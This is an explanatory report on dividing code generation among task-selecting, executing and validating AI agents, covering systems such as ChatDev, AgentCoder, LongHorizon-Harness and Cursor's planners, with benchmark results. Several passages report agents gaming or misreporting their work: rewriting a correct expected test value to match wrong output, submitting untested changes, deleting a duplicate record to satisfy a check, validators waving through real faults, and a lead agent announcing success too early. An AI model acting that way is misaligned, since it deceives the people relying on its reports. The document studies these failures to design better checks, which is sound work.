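# Role separation and trust in multi-agent systems for automated code generation

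## What is role separation among coding agents, and where does the idea come from?

Role separation means dividing software development among several AI agents, so that one agent writes the code and a different one decides whether it is correct. An agent here is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that works on a task in a loop, using tools such as a command shell and a file editor. It reads and edits files, runs the program, checks the output and tries again. Such agents can now turn a written request into finished code, and they produce more code than people can review line by line. People who want to release that code therefore have to rely on evidence about it, which very often also comes from an agent.

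The harness is the software around the models that sets each agent's instructions, tools, permissions and order of work. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the harness includes sandboxes where agents run code in isolation, memory that outlasts a single conversation, and limits on what an agent may access.

### One agent builds a payment service

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives the example of a payment service whose specification, the written statement of what the software must do, says that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. A common failure can violate this requirement. A customer's phone sends a payment and the service stores the transaction, but the reply gets lost. The phone stops waiting and sends the payment again, and the service stores a second transaction.

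The usual remedy is for the phone to attach a unique string, called a key, to the payment and the same key to any retry. The service stores the keys it has handled, and if it receives one again, it returns the old receipt instead of charging again.

Suppose a single agent reads the specification, writes the payment code and writes the tests. A test pairs an input with an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. One test might send a payment, send it again with the same key, and count the stored transactions. The oracle here is the expectation that the count is one. At first the test fails. The agent repairs the code, all the tests pass, and the agent reports that retries are safe.

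The passing tests show that the program did what the agent expected on these inputs and this machine. They don't show that retries are safe, and Sion and April give several reasons why. One is that the agent stops when the tests pass, and far more programs pass a handful of tests than satisfy the specification. For example, a program could pass by recognising the particular key used in the test and doing nothing the second time it sees that key.

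The agent may also misread the requirement. Suppose it takes "retry" to mean any payment of the same amount to the same shop within a minute. Its code discards the second of two such payments, and its test passes because it is based on the same misreading. A customer who buys two coffees separately within a minute is charged for only one, and a customer whose phone retries a payment after two minutes is charged twice.

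An agent can also write correct code but leave most of it unverified, because it tests only what it happened to think of. Sion and April saw this in their own experiment, which included a small payment service. The agent tied each key to the customer's account, as the specification required, but never tested this behavior. The researchers had prepared a faulty copy of the service that tied keys to the login session instead. All the agent's tests passed on that copy, though a customer who logged in again before retrying would have paid twice. The other two failures did not appear, as the agent's final programs passed all the tests that the researchers had withheld from it. Sion and April suspect that a strong model and precise specifications prevented those failures, which seems fair, since the experiment covered only three small services.

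Judgements of finished work can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is the acceptance of wrong work, such as releasing the service that charges twice as safe. A false block is the rejection of correct work. Suppose the specification requires only that a second request create no second transaction, but a test expects an error message in reply. A service that returns the original receipt is correct but fails the test. A test that requires behaviour the specification does not require is a false oracle. Sion and April found that, in two runs, false oracles blocked a correct program by requiring it to accept passwords made of unencodable characters, which the specification did not address.

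A false block wastes effort and may lead an agent to damage working code. But it at least prompts the agents to dispute the decision, whereas after a false pass nobody has a reason to check the code again.

### Three powers

The single agent in the example had three powers. It chose the task, deciding to work on retries and later to move on to refunds, and it did the task. It also changed the evidence record, the stored account of what the system has established about the software, when it marked the retry requirement as met. This last power is easy to overlook because the record may be only a tick in a list or a line in a progress file, but later work depends on it. An agent that relies on that tick when it builds refunds will assume that each purchase has one transaction, and a customer who paid twice will get only half the money back.

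Role separation gives these powers to different agents or programs. A task selector decides what to do next, an executor writes or changes the code, and a validator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, judges whether the executor's work meets its requirements. When they run in sequence, they form a loop of managing, executing and auditing. The names vary from paper to paper, and you can't tell from a role's name whether it may change the record. A task selector may appear as a manager, planner or orchestrator, an executor as a builder, coder or worker, and a validator as an auditor, evaluator, judge, verifier or tester. He, Treude and Lo (2024) reviewed 71 studies in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* and found similar roles recurring in the systems that write code: an orchestrator, a programmer, a reviewer, a tester and sometimes an agent that looks up examples.

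An agent's title can mean very little. A developer can make a tester by taking the same model that wrote the code and adding a prompt that tells it to test carefully, look for bugs and not edit the program. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reproduces a prompt of this kind from ChatDev, an early system that simulates a software company. It tells the chief executive agent to be "an active decision-maker on users' demands and other key policy issues". Such a prompt changes what the model is likely to write, but it does not change what that agent or any other can access.

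Other roles differ in what the agent can see and change. For the payment service, the harness could start the validator in a fresh conversation that includes the specification and the code but not the executor's explanations. It could also give the validator read-only access to the code and reject any change the executor tries to make to the evidence record. A read-only copy of the program stops the tester from editing the original even if the model ignores a prompt that forbids it. Prompting a model to hunt for bugs may well help it find more of them, but a developer has to check the permissions to know what a careless or mistaken agent could damage.

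### Precedents in accounting and critical software

Accountants separated roles long before anyone wrote software. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but he may not issue a cheque against a voucher he prepared himself. The rule applies to each transaction, so the same clerk can do both jobs on different vouchers. Similarly, an agent could write the payment code and validate someone else's refund code.

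The rule, known as separation of duty, entered computer security in 1987 through a paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, which compared military and commercial security policy. The paper prompted a workshop that October, whose proceedings are NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses care less about keeping data secret than about keeping it accurate. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* gives the example of a stock list, which a company can check by counting the goods in its warehouse. If one person both moves the goods and records the movement, the list can become wrong without anybody noticing. An evidence record about software is a ledger in the same sense, since an entry such as "retries are safe" has to match how the running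 service behaves.

Builders of critical software have their own version, independent verification and validation, or IV&V, in which a separate team checks the developers' work. IEEE (1986), the engineers' professional body, issued a standard for planning verification and validation, number 1012, which the US federal government adopted. The current edition, from IEEE (2025), sets two questions: whether a product conforms to its requirements, and whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. (A payment service could meet every line of its specification and still fail the second.)

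The standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem rather than borrowing the developers'. Managerial independence means that they answer to a different organisation, which chooses what to examine and when. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. A volume from the National Academies Press calls independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V, and explains it as the team's freedom to operate without interference or restraint. NASA's software handbook lists nearly the same three types, with "cost" in place of "financial". As a reason for IV&V, it cites the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, where problems came to light well into operations even though the agency's best engineers had worked on the systems. That lesson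 comes from NASA's own IV&V programme, which has an interest in showing that such work is needed.

Sion and April apply the scheme to agents. A technically independent validator does not share the executor's conversation, reasoning or files, and may run on another model. For managerial independence, the executor's loop must not be able to start, configure or stop the validator. Financial independence becomes independence of incentives, since a developer who rewards a validator for passing results gives it the same incentive as the executor.

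### ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentCoder

The early language-model systems with divided roles were modelled on the organisation chart of a software company, not on either precedent. *OrgAgent* (2026) still has a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer alongside its drafter and reviewer.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulated a small firm. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists its full set of roles as chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. Work went through design, coding and testing, and at each step two agents talked, one giving instructions and the other replying with text or code. All the agents were GPT-3.5 with different system prompts. A step ended after two revisions that changed nothing, or after ten rounds of talk.

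When Qian and colleagues removed the roles from ChatDev's prompts, its score on their quality measure fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, the largest drop from any single change they tried, mostly because the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. The measure is the product of three numbers: the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, the share that compile and run, and a similarity score between the text of the request and the code. Qian and colleagues chose these because they thought writing test cases for so many kinds of software was impractical. ChatDev's tester worked from error messages, most often about a missing module. Neither the tester nor the quality score would probably have caught a payment service that charges twice, since such a program can run without errors and contain no placeholders.

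*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) copied a software company's paperwork as well as its roles. A product manager wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into a design, a project manager handed out tasks, an engineer wrote the code and a QA (quality assurance) engineer tested it. The agents exchanged documents and diagrams through a shared pool. Their tools differed somewhat, since the product manager could search the web and the engineer could execute code. They had almost the same access to information, because each agent followed only the messages relevant to its role to avoid clutter but could read the rest.

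In MetaGPT's first versions, the agents' reviews missed errors, so Hong and colleagues had the engineer write and run its own tests, with up to three retries. This raised the share of problems solved on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, by 5.4 percentage points. It also meant that one agent wrote both the code and the tests, as in the payment example. The QA engineer came next and also did more than test. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), in the original code it wrote tests, ran the program and debugged the errors for up to five rounds.

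In *AgentCoder*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave test design to an agent that sees only the task description, not the code. They reasoned that if the programmer forgot an edge case, tests written in the same conversation would probably omit it too. They cut the team to a programmer, a test designer and a "test executor", which is an ordinary Python script with no model in it. The script runs the tests and sends any error messages back to the programmer until all the tests pass, and the program then goes to the user.

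For comparison, Huang and colleagues had one agent write the code and then the tests in a single conversation. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, 61.0% of that agent's tests were correct, compared with 87.8% of the separate designer's. Using the separate designer also raised the share of problems solved from 71.3% to 79.9%. They suggest that seeing the code biases the tests and that doing two jobs distracts the agent, but the comparison does not separate these two effects. Running the tests also mattered. When the programmer only read the designer's tests, without the script to run them, it solved 64.0% of the problems, barely more than the 61.0% it solved alone.

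These gains come from 2023 models. In Sion and April's pilot, a single 2026 agent solved 19 of 20 problems from versions of the same benchmarks with stricter tests, which leaves a team of agents very little to improve.

All three systems used testing to produce better programs, and none of them checked the tester while it ran. Sion and April single out AgentCoder, whose tests serve to improve the code, whereas they want tests that can count as evidence for a release. Huang and colleagues recognised that a wrong test would mislead the programmer, and they later measured how often the test designer's tests were wrong, which with GPT-4 was about one time in ten. They could measure this because every benchmark problem comes with a correct solution, which should pass every correct test, but someone commissioning a new payment service has no correct version to check the tests against.

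## How does a system divide choosing tasks, doing them and recording evidence?

AgentCoder's programmer agent had to write only one short function, and it finished once the tests passed. Building a payment service with accounts, refunds and receipts can take an agent hundreds of steps, most of which depend on the results of earlier ones. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (August 2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba describe a system for work of this length. One agent chooses tasks, a second does them and a third checks the results. The system keeps the evidence record outside all three agents' conversations. Anthropic and Cursor divide coding work in similar ways, but this paper is unusually exact about what each agent receives, returns and may alter.

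Ma and colleagues designed the system to address two weaknesses of ordinary agents. An ordinary agent tracks its progress in the same conversation that holds its commands, error messages and abandoned ideas, so it has more trouble telling current facts from old ones as the conversation grows. It also judges its own work, so when it wrongly decides that a task is done, that mistake stays in the conversation and later steps build on it.

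Some independent evidence suggests that single agents neglect checking. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) examined 193 single-agent runs on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. A second model, GPT-5.5, sorted the content of each of the 4,842 steps into six kinds of activity, such as planning, acting and verifying. The agents did less verifying than any other activity and left it to the end, although runs with more of it tended to succeed. This correlation doesn't prove that more checking would have rescued the failed runs, since an agent close to a solution also has more to check.

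### What each agent sees and may change

The task selector, which Ma and colleagues call the manager, reads the original request, the evidence record and every validator report. It has no access to the environment (the files, running programs and screens that the other agents work on), so it can't open the payment code or query the database. Its main output is a contract for a single subtask, containing a goal, acceptance criteria, limits on what the executor may touch, and references to relevant earlier findings.

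An executor carries out the contract, and it is the only agent with permission to change the environment. It starts in a fresh conversation and can plan, write code, run tests and revise for up to 30 minutes. At the end it writes a short report. The harness discards the rest of the conversation, so the next executor doesn't have to read through its failed attempts. Some executors use the command line and others click and type on a screen. The task selector picks whichever kind suits the subtask.

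The validator, or auditor in the paper, also starts in a fresh conversation. It receives the contract and the executor's report, but not the executor's conversation or reasoning. It may use the report to find relevant files and logs, but must base its conclusions on what it finds in them. In the experiments it had five minutes per round. It may scroll or switch windows to get a better view, but must not alter anything that bears on the task. If the harness detects such a change, the validator's report can no longer support marking anything as completed.

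| Role | Sees | May change | May not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task selector | The request, the evidence record, all the validator's reports | The evidence record and the next contract | The environment, which it can't even view |
| Executor | The request, the record, its contract, the earlier reports cited there, the environment | The environment, within the contract's limits | The evidence record |
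| Validator | Everything the executor sees, plus the executor's report but not its conversation | Its own report and its view of the environment | The work under inspection and the evidence record |

The released software restricts the task selector slightly less than the paper does. According to the notes published with it, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the next task selector may inspect the real workspace after an agent runs out of time. With the DeepSeek backend, the task selector always has read-only access rather than none. The software protects the record by storing each run's state and logs in a folder that is off limits to the task. It also lets a person step in when a run finishes, gets stuck, needs an answer or fails repeatedly.

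### A round in three equations

Ma and colleagues write each agent as a function. Let T be the original task, Sᵢ the evidence record at the start of round i, cᵢ the contract for that round, and eᵢ₋₁ the environment as the previous round left it. The executor's step is:

(eᵢ, oᵢ) = execute(T, Sᵢ, cᵢ; eᵢ₋₁)

The executor takes the task, the record and the contract, works on the environment, and produces a changed environment eᵢ and a report oᵢ. The validator's step is:

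vᵢ = validate(T, Sᵢ, cᵢ, oᵢ; eᵢ)

The validator takes the same documents and the executor's report, inspects the environment as the executor left it, and produces its findings vᵢ. The task selector then closes the round:

(Sᵢ₊₁, qᵢ₊₁, cᵢ₊₁) = select(T, Sᵢ, Vᵢ)

Vᵢ stands for all the findings so far, from v₁ to vᵢ. The task selector uses them to update the record, makes a decision qᵢ₊₁ and, if work remains, writes the next contract.

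Each role's permissions follow from its equation. Only the executor's equation outputs a changed environment. The task selector's equation includes neither the environment nor the executor's report oᵢ. A claim such as "retries are safe" therefore can't pass directly from the executor into the record. The task selector learns about the state of the code only from the validator.

The decision q has four possible values. EXECUTE starts another round with a new contract. DONE ends the run, and the task selector may return it only when the record satisfies the original task and no integrity problem is outstanding. BLOCKED means no permitted action can make progress, for example because the bank's test server has shut down. ASK means the system needs information or authorisation from the user, for example if the specification for the payment service omits how long to keep old keys. In the experiments,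 a run also ended if it reached 25 rounds.

Ma and colleagues report that the validator may confirm an outdated state if new information from a user does not override older evidence.

### What goes into the record

The record has three types of entry. A requirement is a goal or constraint from the original task, such as "a retry never creates a second transaction". An artifact is something the executor made or changed, such as the file with the payment code. A fact is information about the environment that later rounds will need, such as the name of the database table that holds the keys.

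Each entry has a status (completed, pending, blocked or untrusted) and a reference to the findings that support it. Every requirement starts as pending. The paper doesn't define "untrusted" further, but it may mean that the entry's evidence has come into doubt.

The validator reports a completion status and an integrity status. The completion status is complete, incomplete or blocked, depending on the contract's acceptance criteria. The integrity status is clean, suspect or violation, depending on whether files changed that should not have, whether the artifacts are genuine, and whether anyone deleted something the contract protects. The validator also lists the facts it confirmed, the evidence for them and the gaps that remain.

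An executor can meet a task's acceptance criterion by breaking the task's rules. Suppose a contract requires the database to contain one transaction after a retry, and forbids deleting transactions. If the executor's code stores two, the executor could delete the duplicate before reporting. The count would then meet the acceptance criterion, but the deletion would violate the contract, so the task selector could not mark the requirement as completed.

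Updating the evidence record thus takes two agents. The validator establishes the findings and may propose changes, and the task selector decides how to write them into the record. This prevents a validator from marking a requirement as completed by itself. The task selector, in turn, is supposed to have a clean finding before it marks anything as completed. The paper describes this as a rule for the task selector and doesn't mention a program that enforces it, though ordinary code could.

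The split adds less protection than it may seem to. A task selector can detect that a finding contradicts an earlier one or is irrelevant to the requirement, but it can't check whether the finding is true because it has no access to the code. It can also introduce errors by attaching a sound finding to the wrong requirement.

### The payment service in two rounds

Suppose the specification requires that a retry never create a second transaction, even if the customer logs in again before retrying, and that refunds return the full price. The record starts with both requirements marked as pending.

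The task selector returns EXECUTE with a contract for retries. Two requests with the same key must leave only one transaction, even after a new login. The executor writes code that stores each key with the customer's login session, the fault that Sion and April planted in their experiment. It tests the code by sending the same payment twice in one session, finds a single transaction, and reports that retries are safe.

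The validator uses this report to locate the code and the test database. The database contains one transaction, but the code looks up keys by session, so a retry after a new login would create a second one. The validator returns "incomplete" because the work doesn't meet one criterion, and "clean" because nobody has tampered with anything.

The task selector leaves the retry requirement pending. It records the payment code as an unfinished artifact, records that the code stores keys by session, and cites the validator's findings for both. It does not record the executor's claim that retries are safe, so an executor that later builds refunds can't rely on that claim.

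In the second round, the task selector writes a contract that tells the executor to store keys by account instead. The contract also requires a test that pays, logs out, logs in and pays again with the same key, and tells the executor to keep the test's database for inspection. A new executor receives the contract and the first round's findings, makes the change, runs the test and reports success in much the same words as the first executor. This time the validator finds that the code looks up keys by account and that the database holds one transaction after two logins. It returns "complete" and "clean". The task selector marks the retry requirement as completed, cites the new findings and returns EXECUTE again because refunds are still pending.

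The first executor's claim was false and the second's was true, but neither affected the record. The outcome depended on what the validator checked. If it had opened only the test database in the first round, it would have found one transaction and could easily have passed the faulty code.

Read-only access makes this job harder. A payment request writes to the database, so on a strict reading the validator may not send one and can only inspect the code and whatever the executor's test left behind. The rule does seem to let the validator run some programs. In one of the paper's cases, an executor had to write a C program that reproduced the output of a mystery program, and the validator confirmed that the new program compiled and still gave the right output after the original was removed. For a payment service, a developer could give the validator a disposable copy to send payments to.

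### Results and cost

Ma and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles. On WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, they compared it with the same model working alone in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system's executor also ran in Claude Code, so both setups used the same model and basic agent. On OSWorld 2.0, they compared the system with the benchmark's official result for Qwen.

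| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Three roles | Validator's share of tokens | Total tokens, compared with the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 114, mixing screen and command line | 51.8% | 80.7% | 19.4% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89, command line only | 69.7% | 77.2% | 38.1% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108, desktop work | 2.8% | 8.3% | 24.8% (output only) | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

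The largest gain was on *WeaveBench*, the benchmark least related to code. Its tasks require an agent to combine what it sees on a screen with commands and scripts, for example by spotting a slow service in a chart and then changing its timeout setting. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 graded the runs, and a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 counted as a pass. Some tasks also require screenshots as proof of each stage, which gives an obvious advantage to a system that keeps a list of missing evidence. That advantage may not carry over to writing a program that has to pass tests.

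OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on desktop workflows that take a person about an hour and a half. Agents do badly on it, according to *OSWorld2.0*, more because they lose track of constraints and skip verification than because they mishandle the mouse or the code. Separate roles should help with such failures, and a three-role system did complete 9 tasks where a single agent completed 3. But the comparison is not a fair test of separate roles, because the single agent could only use the screen, while the three-role system also had a command shell. The shell may account for some of the gain. The notes for *LongHorizon-Harness* present all three results under "Only the harness changes", which hides this difference in tools.

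Ma and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the OSWorld tasks, with the same difference in tools. In their results table, the single agent completed 7 tasks (20.6%) and the system completed 12 (35.3%). The abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, which would match the same counts out of 35 tasks. The table is the better source because it agrees with the paper's list of individual scores. In that list, the system completed eight tasks that the single agent did not, but failed three that the single agent completed. Two of those three fell from a full score to zero.

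The result that bears on code comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks include building, repairing and configuring software. Hidden tests determine success on most of them. Each system made 267 runs, three per task, and successes rose from 186 to 206. Half of this net gain came from tasks that the benchmark classes as software engineering, where successes rose from 55 to 65 out of 78. Most of the rest came from system administration, where they rose from 16 to 24 out of 27.

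According to Ma and colleagues, the single agent often completed most of a software-engineering task but missed one decisive condition, such as a limit on the compressed size of a program. In one of their examples, the task was to compile the database SQLite with a tool that measures which lines of code run, and the single agent made partial progress but failed. The three-role system put each condition into the contracts, including where to build the program and whether a user could start it from any folder, and its validator checked these conditions over several rounds.

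These figures are only weak evidence that the system writes better code in general. On tasks labelled "coding", a label that overlaps with the other categories, the single agent already had 49 successes out of 54, which left little room for improvement, and the system had 50. On two tasks labelled "images", successes rose from one to six out of six runs. Ma and colleagues name image similarity among the software-engineering tasks that improved, so these two tasks could account for up to half of the gain in software engineering.

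Some categories got worse, with successes falling from 19 to 16 out of 24 in data science and from 11 to 9 out of 12 in mathematics. Ma and colleagues point out that such tasks can depend on thresholds or conventions that an agent can't discover from the files. In those cases, they write, "a misinterpreted contract can still lead to a confidently verified wrong answer". The executor and the validator both work from the task selector's contract, so a misreading by the selector can mislead both, although each also has the original request and could notice the discrepancy.

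On Terminal-Bench, the validator used 38.1% of the system's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) and the task selector used 8.1%, yet the whole system used 24% fewer tokens than the single agent. The executors therefore used only about two fifths as many tokens as the single agent. A likely reason is that they worked in fresh conversations, while an agent in a long conversation has to process its history again at every step.

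Token use also depends on the model. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, the three-role system raised Qwen's average use per task from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model fulfils its contracts in fewer rounds, while a weaker one uses more tokens on repeated attempts.

### How much of the gain comes from the validator?

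Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix includes a test that removes only the validator. The three-role system differs from the single agent in having a validator, a separate record, short contracts, fresh conversations and up to 25 rounds, and any of these could have produced part of the gain.

The paper's case studies suggest that several parts of the three-role system helped. In one task, the single agent kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. The three-role system noted in its record which evidence was missing, and later executors went straight to collecting it. The record and the fresh conversations seem to have helped most there. In another task, the single agent changed a document's headings by editing the file directly, though the task required the word processor LibreOffice, and it scored zero. Ma and colleagues report that the executor in the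 three-role system's run used LibreOffice as required, so the validator only confirmed a correct result, though they credit it with keeping a false claim out of the record.

In a third case, an executor had to take a screenshot of a timeline in Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs, but saved a different view under the timeline's name. The validator did catch this mistake, and a later executor took the right screenshot.

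Other systems have been tested by removing individual features. *VETR* (2026) describes an agent for graphics code with a generator and a visual verifier, and tests each change on the same 280 tasks. Removing the verifier raised the agent's two error measures by 6.6% and 28.2%. Keeping the verifier but having it share a memory with the generator raised them by 12.7% and 23.7%. In this system, giving the generator and verifier separate memories mattered about as much as having a verifier.

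In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested LongHorizon-Harness against their own system and a plain agent that keeps its whole history, using four other benchmarks and three models. LongHorizon-Harness did better than the plain agent in nine of the twelve comparisons and worse in three. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, it gained about nine points on simulated household chores and on office tasks, but less than two on diagnosing software failures and on diagnosing patients. With GLM-5.3, it scored slightly below the plain agent on both kinds of diagnosis. Luo and colleagues explain that a validator can inspect a finished file, but has much less to inspect when progress consists of refining an uncertain hypothesis.

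In their own system, a single agent acts and drafts each update to the record, a separate checker looks for contradictions with the evidence, and the agent then revises its draft. Removing only the check lowered performance on the household chores by 14.9 points with Qwen and about two points with the other models. On medical diagnosis, it lowered performance by less than one point with any of them. Software is more like the chores because a validator can read the code and inspect the results of running it, but neither team removed the checker from a system that was writing software.

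## When does dividing the roles produce better software?

When Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the validator from a team of software-writing agents in *TeamBench*, the team's average score went up. Their benchmark consists of software and data tasks, most of them adapted from real bug reports. Each agent works in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files and tools for its role. The task selector reads the full requirements but can't open the code. The executor edits and runs the code but receives only a short brief and the task selector's messages. The validator reads the requirements, the code and the executor's logs, and gives the verdict. A fixed script then grades the work.

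On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the full team scored 0.5 points higher than a single agent with access to everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the task selector lowered the team's average by 2.4 points, while removing the validator raised it by 5.5 points.

The validators were poor judges. In a separate set of runs that mixed models from three companies, they accepted 49.4% of the submissions that the script rejected. They couldn't run commands, so they had to judge programs by reading them. Kim and colleagues think validators redirected or overwrote work that would have passed. But the containers didn't let validators write to the code, so the damage presumably came from executors that changed working code on bad advice.

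Information also got lost between the agents. Of the critical terms in the task selector's messages, on average only 21% appeared again in the executor's commands and their output. (The true loss is probably smaller, since an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words.)

Running the roles in separate containers did not improve the software. Teams whose roles existed only in their prompts passed about as many tasks as teams with enforced permissions. However, validators restricted only by their prompts tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforcement.

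### Anthropic's validator uses the finished program

Anthropic had better results with a validator that could operate the program it was judging. In March 2026, one of its engineers described a system that builds a whole application from a request of one to four sentences. It has three agents, a planner, a generator (the executor) and an evaluator (the validator). The planner expands the request into a specification but leaves out most technical detail, because a mistake in that detail would carry over into everything built afterwards. The executor also picks the next feature to build, so the system has no separate task selector.

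The work proceeds in sprints of one feature each. Before a sprint, the executor proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The validator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a contract. The executor therefore helps set the standard for its own work, whereas in LongHorizon-Harness the task selector writes the contract. One contract, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria.

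After the sprint, the validator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets software operate a web browser. It clicks through the application as a user would, and tests the server's responses and the state of the database. It then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each grade has a minimum, and if any grade falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the executor gets a detailed list of faults.

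The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same request, for a program that makes retro video games, once as a single agent and once in the three-agent system. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much, but its program produced a game that the engineer could play, up to a wall too high to jump over.

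This comparison used one build of each kind, and the person who designed the system judged both. The planner had also turned the request into a list of 16 features, so the two runs worked from different specifications. A single agent with that list, or with 20 times the budget, might have produced a working game too.

As the validator, Claude would at first find a real fault, then dismiss it as minor and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the grading was reasonable, though the validator still missed bugs in features deep in the application.

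Separation alone therefore did not make the validator strict. The engineer argues for separation on the grounds that agents praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that it is far easier to prompt a separate validator to be sceptical than to prompt an executor to be self-critical.

### A tester for finite element code

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured the effect of a separate tester over many runs. They used finite element programs, which calculate how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving the equations for all of them together. Such programs can run without errors and still produce plausible but wrong numbers. Each of the 17 tasks specified a Python function, and the researchers compared the generated function's outputs with those of a correct version.

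The researchers began with single agents that could run and revise their code, using six models in two harnesses. In 249 runs, the agent submitted an incorrect program. Three language models classified the mistakes the agents made when checking their own work, and a fourth resolved disagreements among the three, which arose in 145 of those runs. A run could involve several mistakes.

| Mistake in checking | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
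|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took properties such as a symmetrical matrix as confirmation that its method was right |
| The tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both |
| The agent adjusted the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
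| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula and submitted it untested |
| The tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

These mistakes led Hamdi and colleagues to try a coder and a tester with separate conversations. The tester receives the program only in compiled form, so it can run the code but can't read the source. It writes tests from the specification, keeps them, and runs them again on each new version. The coder gets written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves. It may run its own code at most three times before handing over a version. Only the tester can submit the program, and the harness accepts it only if the tester has written at least one test and the program passes all of the tester's tests. That rule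 stops the coder from making an untested change just before submission.

In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for a rubber-like material that matched a known solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, as tester, tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. A correction reduced the failures to four. Astra then added a test that moved the whole boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved with it, but one did not. Fable traced the problem to an incorrect derivative. Its third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the researchers' evaluation.

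Hamdi and colleagues ran each task five times. From the number of successes c, they estimated two probabilities: that at least one of three attempts succeeds (Pass@3), and that all three do (Pass³). Writing C(n, 3) for the number of ways to choose three runs out of n, the formulas for one task are:

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

A task with three successes in five runs scores 100% on Pass@3 but 10% on Pass³. Pass³ matters more to someone who can't tell which of the three programs is correct.

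| Setup | Correct programs out of 85 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| Fable, one response, without running code | 74 | 79.4% |
| Astra, one response, without running code | 70 | 68.8% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 79 | 88.8% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 75 | 84.7% |

Astra wrote nine more correct programs with a tester than without one, and Fable wrote one more. Fable's Pass³ still rose by about five points because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. The pair with Astra as coder reached 97.6% on Pass@3, the highest result in the study.

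The comparison can't show how much of this came from the tester, because neither Fable nor Astra worked as a single agent that could run its code. Claude Opus 5 raised its Pass³ from 65.9% to 77.1% without a tester when it could run and revise its programs, though GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at about 38%. Part of Astra's 20-point gain probably also comes from running code, and Hamdi and colleagues call for a comparison with single agents on the same computing budget.

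The testers approved the final program in all 170 runs, but 16 of those programs were wrong. The pair with Fable as tester did better by four programs, even though Astra wrote better tests in a separate exercise. In that exercise, the models wrote tests without running anything, and 82.6% of Astra's tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 49.9% of Fable's. The four-program difference may be luck, but writing a single batch of tests is also a different task from checking a program over several rounds.

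### Cursor's planners, workers and judges

Cursor, which makes a code editor, divided the roles so that hundreds of agents could work on one program. Its agents had equal status at first, as Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026. Each agent looked at a shared file, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file prevented two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. When Cursor tried a version without locks, the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts.

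Cursor next split the agents into planners and workers. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start other planners for parts of the project. Each worker completed one task without seeing the larger plan. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the whole project was finished and, if not, called for another cycle. Because the judge assessed the project as a whole, faulty code could remain in it from one cycle to the next. With this division, the agents wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week.

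A month later, Lin described the designs in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The final design has no judge. Cursor had removed it in an earlier version because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. In that earlier version, one lead agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and decided when the work was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce success too early, and Lin concluded that it had too many roles. Cursor then separated planning from coding again without bringing back the judge, so its experience supports an independent task selector more than an independent validator.

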